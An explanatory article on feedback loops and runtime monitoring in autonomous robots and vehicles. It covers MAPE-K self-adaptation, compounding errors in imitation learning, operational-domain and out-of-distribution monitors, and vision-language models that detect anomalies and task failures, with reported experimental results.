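# Context-aware feedback loops in autonomous systems: monitoring, correction and failure

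## What is a context-aware feedback loop, and how does a machine drift?

A feedback loop is a repeated cycle in which a system measures the result of its actions and adjusts the next one. A room thermostat, for example, measures the air temperature, compares it with the set temperature, switches the heater on or off, and after a short wait measures again. A feedback loop is context-aware when the adjustment also depends on context, meaning the facts about a machine's surroundings and situation that bear on which action is appropriate. An ordinary thermostat is not context-aware because it measures only air temperature. If somebody opens a window in January, it keeps the heater running even though the heat is escaping outside.

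A machine that moves among people needs more measurements than that. For example, a robot delivering parcels from a depot to nearby offices might reach a loading ramp in the rain. Its software commands a speed of one metre per second and the wheels turn at that speed, but camera images show the robot moving up the ramp at only 0.7. Like the thermostat's reading, this difference measures the result of the last action. Other measurements cover the robot's own health and performance, such as its battery charge, its motor temperature and the number of recent ramps it climbed without help. A third group describes its surroundings, including the gradient, the dark sheen on the concrete and a person coming down with a trolley.

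A loop that measured only slip could not reliably select the right correction. If the machine slips on dark, wet concrete while all its motors are running normally, it should climb more slowly. The same slip on dry concrete, with one motor hot, suggests a fault, so the machine should go to the workshop.

The robot's policy is the rule or trained network that turns what it senses into its next action. A monitor is a component that checks the machine or its surroundings during operation and can raise an alarm. The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. For this robot, those might be pavements and ramps of up to eight per cent, in daylight, without ice. The robot also needs a fallback, which is a simpler or more cautious behaviour, such as crawling or stopping, that it can switch to after an alarm.

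A monitor can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or fail to raise one when something is (a miss). Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, counts these errors by whole runs. An alarm at any point in a run that ends in failure is correct, and the earliest such alarm gives the detection time. Raising no alarm throughout a successful run is also correct. Under this convention, if a robot slips, triggers an alarm and then reaches the top of the ramp anyway, the alarm counts as false, even though it might have been useful to a person standing on the ramp.

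### The cycle, step by step

Software engineers call a machine of this kind self-adaptive. Weyns, in *An Introduction to Self-Adaptive Systems*, divides such a system into two parts. One part does the job users want, which for the robot means steering to the right address. The other is a feedback loop that observes both the working part and its environment, and changes the working part when necessary. Weyns treats context-aware computing as an older, related field. Its systems sense a situation and trigger actions in response, but they do not need a separate supervising loop, although engineers can add one.

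The supervising part usually follows a design called MAPE-K, which stands for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with shared knowledge. *Software architecture-based self-adaptation in robotics* (Alberts, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 37 studies, treats MAPE-K as the established reference model and credits it in part to Kephart and Chess (2003). On the ramp it would work as follows.

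In the monitor phase the software gathers raw readings and reduces them to a short summary: 30 per cent wheel slip, a six per cent gradient, rain, all motors normal. In the analyse phase it compares these with stored limits. Suppose the limit is 15 per cent slip for half a second, and the robot has exceeded it, so something has to change. All six wheels are slipping alike, which makes a wet surface a more likely cause than a broken wheel. In the plan phase the software compares the options, which are to climb at 0.4 metres per second, take the lift and lose four minutes, or stop and call for a person. The robot has to avoid sliding back into anybody and deliver by noon, and the slow climb meets both goals. In the execute phase the supervising software writes the new speed limit into the navigation software, which keeps steering as before.

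Knowledge is the store that all four phases share. It holds the map, the limits, the goals and a model of how the robot behaves at different speeds. After the climb, the robot records there that this ramp is slippery in rain. The cycle then starts again with a new slip reading. If the slip is still 25 per cent at the lower speed, either the analysis was wrong or the plan was too mild, and taking the lift becomes an option.

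This robot slowed down only after it had begun to slip. Weyns would call this way of running the loop a reactive policy. With the new entry in its store, the robot could be proactive on the next wet morning and slow down before it reaches the ramp. Adjustments can also go beyond a speed limit. In an example from Alberts and colleagues, a robot in an unsafe position might replace its navigation component with one that lets a human steer it to safety.

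MAPE-K is less precisely defined than its four-box diagram suggests. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Ali, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) reports that there is no standard or formal understanding of what it means for a system to adopt MAPE-K, which makes it hard to trace a robot's code back to the design. The paper also describes an extension, MAPLE-K, that checks whether an adaptation is legitimate. Presumably, a lower speed limit would pass this check and a detour along the main road would not.

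### Three sources of drift

Drift is a gradual or sudden departure from appropriate behaviour, caused by accumulated errors or changed conditions. Weyns names three sources of the changes and uncertainties that a self-adaptive system must handle: its environment, the system itself and its goals. A slightly different division is more useful for a moving machine, because one of the most common problems can occur without a change in any of these.

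A machine drifts when small errors accumulate. Suppose a soft tyre pulls the delivery robot one centimetre to the left for every metre it travels. The error isn't noticeable over a single metre, but after fifty metres without a correction the robot is half a metre off course and at the kerb.

The second source is a change in the surroundings, as with the wet ramp. For trained policies, the change can be much slighter than rain. Agia reports that vision-language-action models, large trained policies that take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements, remain highly sensitive to an object's shape, position and appearance, to the lighting, and even to the phrasing of the instruction. Engineers call an input out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data used to build the trained component. According to Agia, it is hard to see where the reliable region of a modern policy's training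 data ends, so a shift that looks trivial to a person may already lie outside it.

The remaining source is a goal or rule that no longer fits the situation. Suppose the robot's rule is to wait until the path ahead is clear, and the street has a market on Saturdays. The path never clears, so the robot stands there all afternoon, blocking people with pushchairs. Its measurements all match expectations, with no slip, fault or collision. A monitor that compares performance with the rule detects no problem because the robot is following the rule, even though the rule is unsuitable here. Fixing the rule may also take more than changing a value. Weyns notes that changing a threshold can be a simple update, whereas adding a goal requires changes to the supervising software and often to the sensors and actuators it relies on.

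These sources reinforce one another. A wet patch can cause the first small error. Once the robot has wandered half a metre off its line, it sees the street from an unfamiliar angle, which has the same effect as a change in its surroundings.

### How small errors compound

Research on imitation learning, which trains a policy on demonstrations, has analysed that last effect mathematically. Say a human operator drives the delivery robot along its route many times, always down the middle of the pavement, and a network learns to reproduce the operator's commands. The data contain thousands of views from the middle and hardly any from the kerb. When the trained policy makes a small mistake and drifts towards the kerb, it must act on views for which it has few examples, so it is more likely to make another mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, traced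 the problem to ordinary machine learning's assumption that test inputs are independent of the learner and similar to the training inputs. That assumption is false here because a policy influences its own future inputs.

They showed that the resulting penalty can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result compactly. Let a task last T steps, and let each step cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (complete failure). Let e be the rate at which the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations that the demonstrator meets. Then

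cost of the policy ≤ cost of the demonstrator + T²e.

If a policy agrees with its demonstrator 99 per cent of the time (e = 0.01) over 100 steps (T = 100), the added term is 100. The penalty for each step is at most 1, so the total can never exceed 100 anyway. The bound therefore does not rule out the policy failing at every step.

A policy can reach the limit if it always gets the first of 100 steps wrong and rolls off the loading dock, though it would have got the other 99 right. Its average error on the demonstrator's route is one in a hundred, but it fails on all 100 steps. If each step instead carries an independent 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake, the expected number of failed steps is about 37, which is still very poor for a policy that scores 99 per cent on the training data.

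A second theorem gives the better figure. If one wrong action can add at most u to the total cost when the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards, the policy's added cost over the whole run is at most uTe. Ross and colleagues prove this by handing control to the demonstrator one step later each time and adding up the differences in cost. Each extra step under the policy adds at most u, and only when the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's. A competent driver corrects a ten-centimetre swerve on a wide pavement in about one step, so u is near 1, and for the same e and T the bound is 1 instead of 100. At the edge of the dock, u is as large as the number of steps remaining, and the bound rises back towards 100.

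The figures 100 and 1 are not directly comparable, because the two bounds use different error rates. In the second theorem, e is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself brings about, including views of the kerb, and training on clean demonstrations does nothing to keep that rate at one per cent. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). In each of many rounds, the learned policy drives, the demonstrator labels each situation it reached with the correct action, and the next policy trains on the old and new data together. For the linear bound to apply, mistakes must be recoverable and the policy must have learned to recover from them.

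The T² bound can be pessimistic. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that the known example which makes it tight is an artificial problem with three states. They analysed plain imitation under the logarithmic loss, a training score based on the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action. For a consistent demonstrator and a single policy used at every step, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows only in proportion to T, and it need not grow with T at all when the total cost of a run has a fixed ceiling. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the policy's shortfall against the demonstrator did not increase with the length of the run. The theory assumes that the network can represent the demonstrator's behaviour exactly.

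For physical machines, however, errors can grow faster than the T² bound suggests. The bound counts each action as right or wrong, which suits a choice between left and right. But a steering angle is continuous, and a trained network will almost never reproduce it exactly, so it counts as wrong nearly every time and the bound gives no useful guarantee. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) instead measures the size of the deviation. It constructs problems in which disturbances die away by themselves and the demonstrator is smooth and predictable, and proves that any smooth, deterministic imitator can still make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. The demonstrations fit two possible systems, and the imitator cannot copy the demonstrator without destabilising one of them. In a simulation of such a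 system, sending no commands eventually worked better than every learned policy. These too are worst cases, and the paper lists remedies, including demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations and policies that commit to several actions at a time.

Robots often commit to several actions at once, a practice called action chunking. The policy predicts a short sequence and the robot carries out part of it without looking again, sometimes for as long as a second, which delays correction. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used action chunking to test how much compounding matters, on a simulated task of screwing a leg into a table top. With only 100 demonstrations from a scripted expert, the robot did best when it executed four actions between looks, a sign that errors were compounding. With 200 to 1,000 demonstrations, the effect was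 modest and the robot did better when it looked more often. This is only one simulated task, but it suggests that the quadratic penalty matters mainly when data are scarce.

Observing more often does not guarantee that a machine will correct its drift. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) injected a small action error into simulated robots across twelve manipulation tasks and measured whether the deviation grew or shrank over the following steps. The remaining actions were first replayed without new observations. Then, for tasks that had a trained policy, the policy chose a new action at every step. Most of the measurements were too small or too noisy to classify. Among the rest, growth was more common than decay, and letting the policy choose at every step seldom turned a growing error into one that clearly shrank. The policies had new measurements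 at every step but still lacked the corrective action, so Goyal argues for training them on deliberate disturbances that expose them to the deviations they will have to recover from.

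## How does a machine tell that its surroundings have changed?

The delivery robot on the wet ramp slowed down only after its wheels had begun to slip. A monitor of its surroundings could have raised an alarm at the foot of the ramp. The simplest such monitor compares measurements with the limits of the operational design domain. Others compare each camera image with the training data, or check whether the objects in a scene have their usual meaning.

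### Checking the stated limits

The delivery robot's limit checks might use a tilt sensor for the eight per cent gradient, a light sensor for daylight and a thermometer for the risk of ice. Each check compares one number with one limit, so an engineer can read the rule and test it.

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) tried this at the German Aerospace Center in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, using a six-rotor drone in place of an air taxi. An air taxi must not land while anyone is on the landing pad, so a neural network looks for people in images from a downward-facing camera. The drone could fly at up to 100 metres and 15 metres per second, but the team set narrower limits for the network: an altitude of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of up to 10 metres per second, a camera within 10 degrees of vertical, and a position inside a mapped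 part of the airfield. Each limit protects image quality. A person seen from higher up covers fewer pixels, speed causes blur, and tilt changes a person's outline. Beyond the airfield, the background fills with trees, cars and houses.

Even a simple limit can take some calculation to check. Satellite positioning gave the drone's height above a standard model of the Earth's shape, so the software subtracted the terrain's height, taken from a stored map, to find the drone's height above the ground.

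The team flew twelve times, with mannequins in place of people, and deliberately broke the limits on some flights by going too high, too low or too fast, or by tilting the camera 45 degrees. In a sample of 587 images from all the flights, the network found 51 per cent of the mannequins, and 74 per cent of its detections were correct. For images taken within the limits, these figures rose to 87 and 96 per cent. The limits therefore separated good conditions from bad ones, although the network still missed 13 per cent of the mannequins within them. The size of the improvement depends on how many bad flights the team included, so it doesn't show how much an ordinary landing would benefit. The team had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot, so a pilot would have had to act on its warnings.

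A monitor can check only the limits it has data for. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Its operational design domain required clear daylight without fog or rain, but their data set had no weather records, so their monitor checked only the aircraft's position and angles. They also found that 64 per cent of the 12,212 training images in this public data set lay inside the domain's landing path.

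A plain limit check warns only once the machine has crossed the limit, which may be too late for a car entering a fog bank. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) instead proposes forecasting the measured conditions several steps ahead and calculating the probability that they will leave the system's operating domain. The driver gets a standard warning if this probability passes a lower threshold and a critical warning if it passes a higher one.

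Engineers can also let software learn the limits. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* defines the domain as the conditions under which using the trained component does not endanger the machine. The learned monitor predicts from a sequence of observations whether the machine is about to leave those conditions. The learning procedure searches for cases that a candidate monitor gets wrong and uses them to refine the next one. Such a monitor could in principle learn combinations that nobody would think to write down, such as rain that is harmless at 30 kilometres per hour but dangerous at 60 on one type of road surface, although the cases it learns from limit how accurate its boundary can be.

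### Measuring distance from the training data

An input can satisfy every stated limit and still be unfamiliar to the network. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) give an example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. For a car developed for the European market, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the operational design domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in so few training images that the network never learns it. Checking limits on rain or speed would not reveal this problem, so out-of-distribution detection compares the input with the training data.

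The German team tried a simple version of this. Their software reduced each image to four numbers: its brightness, its colour saturation, the variety of its grey levels (a stand-in for contrast) and the share of its pixels that lie on edges. For the last flight, they stuck three layers of transparent tape over the camera lens to simulate blur. The first three numbers hardly changed, but the edge value stayed at or below 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 in the comparison flights. This blur would be easy to detect with the edge measure, but a monitor without it would probably have missed the change. The result comes from one flight with one kind of damage.

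Four such numbers cannot distinguish a stop sign from an advertisement of the same colours. Many detectors therefore use features, the numbers that a trained network computes internally just before it gives its answer. Training images of the same class, such as stop signs, tend to have similar features and form a cluster. A common score, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a new image lies from the nearest cluster, relative to the normal spread of the training images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the formula with a minus sign in front. Without it, a higher score means a stranger image:

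d(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

Here e(x) is the row of features for image x, μ_c is the average row for training class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how much they vary together. Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 10. An image 5 units from the average on the first feature alone scores 25, while one 5 units away on the second alone scores only 0.25, because ordinary images often differ by that much on the second feature.

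To turn the score into an alarm, engineers calculate it for ordinary inputs and set a threshold near the top of the resulting range. If 95 per cent of ordinary scores fall below the threshold, about one ordinary image in twenty will cause a false alarm. With a camera that takes ten images a second, that means a false alarm every two seconds on average.

Li and colleagues argue that this method has a deeper flaw, because a network learns only the features that help with its own task. They trained one on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could pick out dogs. The network's training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped heavily. When a dog was paired with an image from the trained classes, the dog received the more unusual score only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

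Larger networks trained on a thousand classes had similar trouble. Keeping only the most informative combinations of features improved detection by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best combinations for detecting one kind of novelty worked badly for others, and an engineer does not know in advance which kind a robot will meet.

### Familiar objects with an unusual meaning

A truck carrying traffic lights to a building site can defeat both kinds of monitor. The weather and speed are within limits, and the traffic lights look familiar because they are real. Their meaning has changed, though, because lights on the back of a truck do not control the junction. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the term semantic anomaly for familiar objects in unusual arrangements or contexts. Documented failures of self-driving perception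 on real roads have involved a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights and a picture of a stop sign on a billboard.

Large language models have enough general knowledge to recognise many of these cases, but they can be too slow for a moving machine. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 took an average of 18.88 seconds to reason through a scene and reply. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 260 metres in that time. The researchers therefore combined a fast detector with a slower reasoning model.

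The fast detector starts with a text list of the objects in view, such as "traffic light on a truck". A small language model converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The software then looks for the closest matches among stored embeddings from earlier, uneventful trips. It raises an alarm if the new scene is less similar to its closest matches than 95 per cent of the stored scenes are to theirs. On the drone's onboard computer, listing the objects took 0.025 seconds and computing the embedding took another 0.028.

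An alarm starts the slow stage. A large language model receives the description of the scene and a list of fallbacks, and either chooses one or lets the machine carry on. While the model works, the planner has to keep every fallback possible. It calculates a path to each one, and all the paths must share an opening stretch that lasts as long as the model could take to answer. A drone with two emergency landing sites, for example, slows down and descends along the shared stretch, then turns towards one of them when the answer arrives. Sinha and colleagues prove that the machine will reach the chosen site within a fixed time, provided that a workable plan existed at the start and the answer never takes longer than the planner allows.

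In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the site that the language model had chosen. A planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the delay succeeded in 23 per cent, and one that started planning only after detecting danger succeeded in 15 per cent. However, the simulation allowed only 1.5 seconds for an answer. GPT-4 took 18.88 seconds, and the older model that the team used on a real drone took 3.10 seconds.

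The 100 per cent figure also does not measure whether the language model chose well. In a separate test of this, using written descriptions of air-taxi flights, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89 per cent of the dangerous anomalies and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. The real drone chose sensibly in the few situations the team set up. It diverted when another drone occupied its landing box, and hovered in a holding area when the alternative box was occupied too. When an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the fast detector, the language model correctly let the drone land.

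The team also tested the fast detector in a driving simulator, on scenes based on documented failures. With a mid-sized language model, it detected 95 per cent of the anomalies with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. A detector using the Mahalanobis distance detected 40 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 13 per cent. The language model had the advantage of a perfect list of objects from the simulator. A version that worked directly from camera images detected 86 per cent of the anomalies, also with 5 per cent false alarms. But when the stored trips left out the routes on which the anomalies appeared, this version's false-alarm rate rose to 57 per cent, because it reacted to unfamiliar streets where nothing unusual was happening.

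Later systems have tried to remove the wait. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, points out that time spent diagnosing a problem may cause the collision the diagnosis was meant to prevent. FORTRESS, the system in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), does the slow reasoning before any alarm. During normal operation, large models occasionally identify safe places to go and predict what could go wrong. After an alarm, the robot only has to plan a path to one of those places that avoids unsafe areas. On synthetic tests and data from a four-legged robot, FORTRESS judged safety more accurately than slow models that reasoned on the spot. It also made planning succeed more often in simulation and on a real drone.

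Other work has focused on accuracy. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) argues that just asking a vision-language model whether a scene is abnormal is unreliable. Its system, SAVANT, first describes the street, the infrastructure, the movable objects and the environment separately, then judges the image together with those descriptions. People check the results, which are then used to train a smaller model that can judge an image in one step.

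These systems judge the scene, but a car can respond well or badly to the same scene. For example, a car should drive past a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, and braking for it may cause a crash. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a monitor that judges the car's action. The monitor shows a vision-language model a short video that ends before the decisive moment. The model predicts whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait, and the monitor compares this prediction with what the car did.

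They tested it on 235 computer-generated clips, from a collection whose scenarios include traffic signals carried as cargo. It judged 83.0 per cent of the clips correctly, compared with 74.5 per cent when the same model watched the video and gave a verdict in one step. Misses fell from 51 to 25, while false alarms rose from 9 to 15. In a variant that used hand-marked decision times, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, such as a water-filled fire hose across the road. Failing to react is often the more dangerous error. This variant took a median of 46.9 seconds on a data-centre processor, so for now the method is better suited to reviewing recorded drives than to giving warnings during a drive.

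### Does novelty predict error?

Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs might be a poor safety monitor, because a network may handle an unusual input correctly and make an error on a familiar one. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a monitor should catch the network's errors, whether or not the input is new. It uses the term "out-of-model-scope" for the inputs that a particular network gets wrong.

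Detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from detecting errors. In one experiment, a neural network's accuracy fell from 94 per cent to 80, 55 and then 38 per cent as small photographs of animals and vehicles were gradually brightened. There is no obvious point at which the photographs become out-of-distribution. A monitor that rejected all of them at the 80 per cent stage would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. A monitor that accepted all the originals would let through the 6 per cent that the network got wrong even though they were familiar.

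To find out how much this matters, the team simulated a perfect novelty detector, which they could do because they had assembled the test images and knew which ones came from outside the training distribution. They ran 54 tests, combining 27 data sets with two network designs. When the outside images showed entirely new kinds of object, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93 per cent of the network's errors, and the rest were mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the outside images were brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of familiar ones, or had been altered to deceive the network, and it also rejected many correct answers. The team also compared six real monitors and found that the results depended on whether they measured how well the monitors detected novelty or error, so an engineer who chose a monitor by its novelty results could pick the wrong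 one.

Later work has accepted much of this argument. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, wherever the inputs come from. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a review that shares several authors with the original objection, takes the same view but keeps the different kinds of novelty as a checklist for testing. A monitor that catches errors caused by fog may miss those caused by a dog crossing the road when the network has no category for dogs.

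Hodge and colleagues instead define out-of-distribution more broadly, to include gaps in what the network has learned. By this definition, a traffic sign that appeared in the training data counts as out-of-distribution if the network failed to learn it. This brings the two terms closer in meaning but doesn't solve the practical problem, because a detector that only compares inputs with the training data would still not flag that sign.

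Dario, Guérin and colleagues tested whether the approaches work better together. Their runway network made an error on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 test images. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against the stated domain. A second used the German team's four image properties. A third tried to predict errors directly by comparing the network's internal values with those from its correct detections. The table gives the results as percentages of all test images.

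| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Stated domain | 4.6 | 15.9 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 15.0 |
| Network's internal values | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| All three together | 9.7 | 31.1 |

The monitors mostly caught different errors, so combining them stopped almost half of the errors. The combination also rejected nearly two in five of the network's correct results, which Dario and colleagues consider too many for a safety-critical system. The monitor that tried to predict errors did as well as the others while rejecting less than half as many correct results, as Guérin's argument would suggest.

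The advantage disappeared when the team degraded the images. Under the heaviest noise, the network failed on 81.6 per cent of them. The monitor of internal values caught failures on only 4.7 per cent of the images, presumably because the noise had disturbed the values it relied on. The image-property monitor caught every failure by rejecting every image. That is reasonable when the network is wrong four times out of five, but the same monitor was far too strict in moderate fog, where it rejected images that the network had handled correctly, and these made up 58.7 per cent of all images. Dario and colleagues recommend checking for obvious novelty first, then using the error-based monitor on the remaining inputs. Their results support keeping novelty detection as a safeguard against badly degraded inputs, even though it predicts individual errors poorly.

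The two-speed design of Sinha and colleagues deals with half of the objection. The fast detector sends a harmless novelty, such as the keyboard, to the slow model, which can dismiss the alarm. But a familiar-looking scene that the network misreads will not trigger the fast detector, so the slow model never receives it.

Catching those errors requires evidence about the network's answers. The correct answer is usually unavailable while a machine is working, but sometimes it becomes available soon afterwards. A car that predicts where a cyclist will be in two seconds can check the prediction once those two seconds have passed. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) uses this delayed evidence. Its monitor tracks prediction errors over time and raises an alarm when their statistical pattern changes, even if the street looks the same.

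## How does a machine tell that its own performance is slipping?

If a delivery robot has a worn wheel but is on a familiar street in good weather, monitoring its surroundings won't reveal the problem. To detect the wear, its software has to compare what the robot does with what it should be doing. This is fairly easy for a quantity such as speed, which a simple model can predict. It is harder for a trained policy that folds cloth, because nobody can write down exactly how the cloth should look at each moment.

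### Predicting the next measurement

Suppose the robot's motion model predicts a speed of 0.40 metres per second and the robot's camera measures 0.31. The difference, 0.09, is the residual. Whether it should trigger an alarm depends on how large residuals usually are. If their standard deviation in normal driving is 0.03, this one is three standard deviations from zero.

For several measurements at once, engineers combine the residuals into one number, the normalised squared residual:

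d² = rᵀ S⁻¹ r

Here r is the column of residuals and S is their covariance matrix in normal operation. The formula has the same form as the Mahalanobis distance, with the predicted measurement in place of the average of the training images. For a single measurement, it is the residual divided by its standard deviation, squared: (0.09 / 0.03)² = 9.

If the noise is normally distributed, d² for one measurement exceeds 6.63 in 1 per cent of fault-free checks and 10.83 in 0.1 per cent. A value of 9 would trigger an alarm with the threshold set at 6.63 but not at 10.83. With ten checks a second, the lower threshold would cause a false alarm about every ten seconds, and the higher one about every 100 seconds.

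A slightly worn wheel might reduce the speed by only 0.03, which is one standard deviation. At the lower threshold, a single check would detect this only about 6 per cent of the time. Averaging helps because it partly cancels random noise but preserves a constant shortfall. If the noise is independent from one check to the next, the average of 20 residuals has a standard deviation of about 0.0067, so the same shortfall is 4.5 standard deviations from zero. Averaging delays detection by two seconds.

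This test only checks whether the machine responded to its commands as predicted. If a trained policy sends a robot arm to the wrong shelf and the arm moves there smoothly, the residual stays near zero. Detecting such failures requires monitoring the policy itself.

### Comparing successive plans

Agia describes a monitor called Sentinel, which looks for erratic planning and a lack of progress as signs that a trained policy is failing.

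The first check uses action chunking. Suppose each plan has 16 actions and the robot executes eight before the policy plans again. The last eight actions of the old plan and the first eight of the new one then cover the same moments, and in a normal run they should roughly agree. If the old plan passes an obstacle on the left and the new one passes it on the right, the robot may hit it.

A direct comparison of two plans would cause false alarms, because the policies that Sentinel monitors are partly random. Faced with the same scene twice, such a policy may choose left once and right once, and both may be good choices. Sentinel therefore draws a whole batch of possible plans each time and measures the statistical distance between the old batch and the new one. If half the plans go left and half go right in both batches, the distance is small. It becomes large when the mixture changes. The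 monitor adds up these distances as the run continues:

η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dⱼ

Here Dⱼ is the distance between the latest two batches. The method raises an alarm when η passes a threshold. Because the distances accumulate, slight jitter throughout a run can trigger an alarm even if no single distance is unusual.

A robot can also fail while its plans remain consistent, for example by stalling or by putting an object in the wrong place. To catch these failures, Sentinel sends a vision-language model the video of the run so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. The model reasons about the robot's progress and outputs "ok" or "failure". In Agia's tests, GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply. That is too slow to prevent a collision, but a stalled robot seldom needs an urgent response.

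Agia tested Sentinel on three simulated tasks (pushing a block, closing a box and covering an object) and one real task, in which a mobile robot pushed a chair. To cause failures, the researchers changed the size of the objects or placed them outside the positions used in training. The alarm threshold for the plan comparison was the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs, with 50 runs for each simulated task and ten for the chair. The table gives the results for the box and the chair as percentages. The box results cover both ordinary and unusual sizes, and most of the box failures were erratic.

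| Monitor | Box: failures detected | Box: false alarms | Chair: failures detected | Chair: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan comparison | 99 | 6 | 80 | 10 |
| Vision-language model | 77 | 9 | 90 | 0 |
| Both (Sentinel) | 100 | 13 | 100 | 10 |

On the box task, adding the vision-language model gained almost nothing and doubled the false alarms. It was far more useful in a separate set of simulated runs where the policy mostly failed to make progress. The plan comparison alone detected 44 per cent of the failures in those runs, while the two methods together detected 93 per cent and raised the false alarm rate by seven percentage points. When the model received a single image from the box task instead of the video, it answered "failure" for every run, including the successful ones.

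The perfect score on the chair test is weak evidence because the test had only ten failed and ten successful runs. A monitor that detects three in four failures on average would still have about a 6 per cent chance of catching all ten.

Other researchers have since had less success with the plan comparison. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline for its own monitor on newer policies. The plan comparison's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm, was 51 to 58 per cent in simulation and 55 to 72 per cent on a real robot. Guessing would score 50 per cent, while Agia's figures for the box task work out at over 96 per cent.

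The method also takes a lot of computation, because it needs many sampled plans at every step. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses only the one plan that the policy already produces. Its monitor measures how far the new plan departs from the unexecuted part of the old one, then divides this by the speed of the planned movement, since a one-centimetre disagreement is more serious when the robot is inserting a peg than when it is crossing the table. It then smooths the result, giving each new value a weight of one tenth, because a successful robot may change its plan occasionally.

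They added a second monitor for cases where the plans agree but the policy is in an unfamiliar situation. It calculates the Mahalanobis distance of the network's features from the training data. Each future action in a plan has its own set of features, and the monitor uses the largest distance among them. Together, the two monitors added 1 to 3 milliseconds, or about 2 per cent, to each planning step.

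Seligmann and colleagues tested two vision-language-action models on six real tasks, with roughly 80 runs for each combination of model and task. They scored each monitor by the area under a curve that plots the share of alarms that are correct against the detection rate, where a perfect score is 1. The single-plan comparison beat the batch comparison in nine of the twelve combinations, sometimes by a wide margin, such as 0.92 to 0.35 on a task with blocks. The researchers suspect that the batches include alternatives the robot never pursued, which make an ordinary choice between two routes look inconsistent. In simulation, the batch comparison was almost perfect for one policy (1.00) and poor for the other (0.45), so its value seems to depend heavily on the policy.

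The plan comparison worked best when the robot made jerky movements. The feature distance worked better when the robot endlessly repeated a failed attempt or fell back on a default movement. Combining them gave good results on most tasks but could weaken a strong signal. On a kitchen task, the plan comparison scored 0.99 for one policy on its own and 0.74 when combined with the feature distance. Neither monitor is reliable when the robot confidently stops too early or ignores its instruction, since both the plans and the features may look normal. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a vision-language model for such failures, as Sentinel does.

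### How well do vision-language models judge success?

The value of that addition depends on how often the model's verdict is right. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms, collected from 14 public sources. Each model had to decide from the instruction and the recording of a finished attempt whether it had succeeded. About three quarters of the failures had happened naturally, whereas many earlier tests relied on staged mistakes.

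The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached an average balanced accuracy of 77 per cent. GPT-4o, which Agia used for the chair, reached 69 per cent. Five models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than all but the smallest of the general-purpose models. Two of the five classified almost every recording as a failure.

Results depended mainly on what the model had to detect. The best models were close to perfect when an object had clearly moved to the right place or the wrong one. They were close to chance when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg had gone all the way into its hole, and no model exceeded 60 per cent on one such assembly task. This difference may explain why GPT-4o did so well with the chair, a large object whose movement is easy to see.

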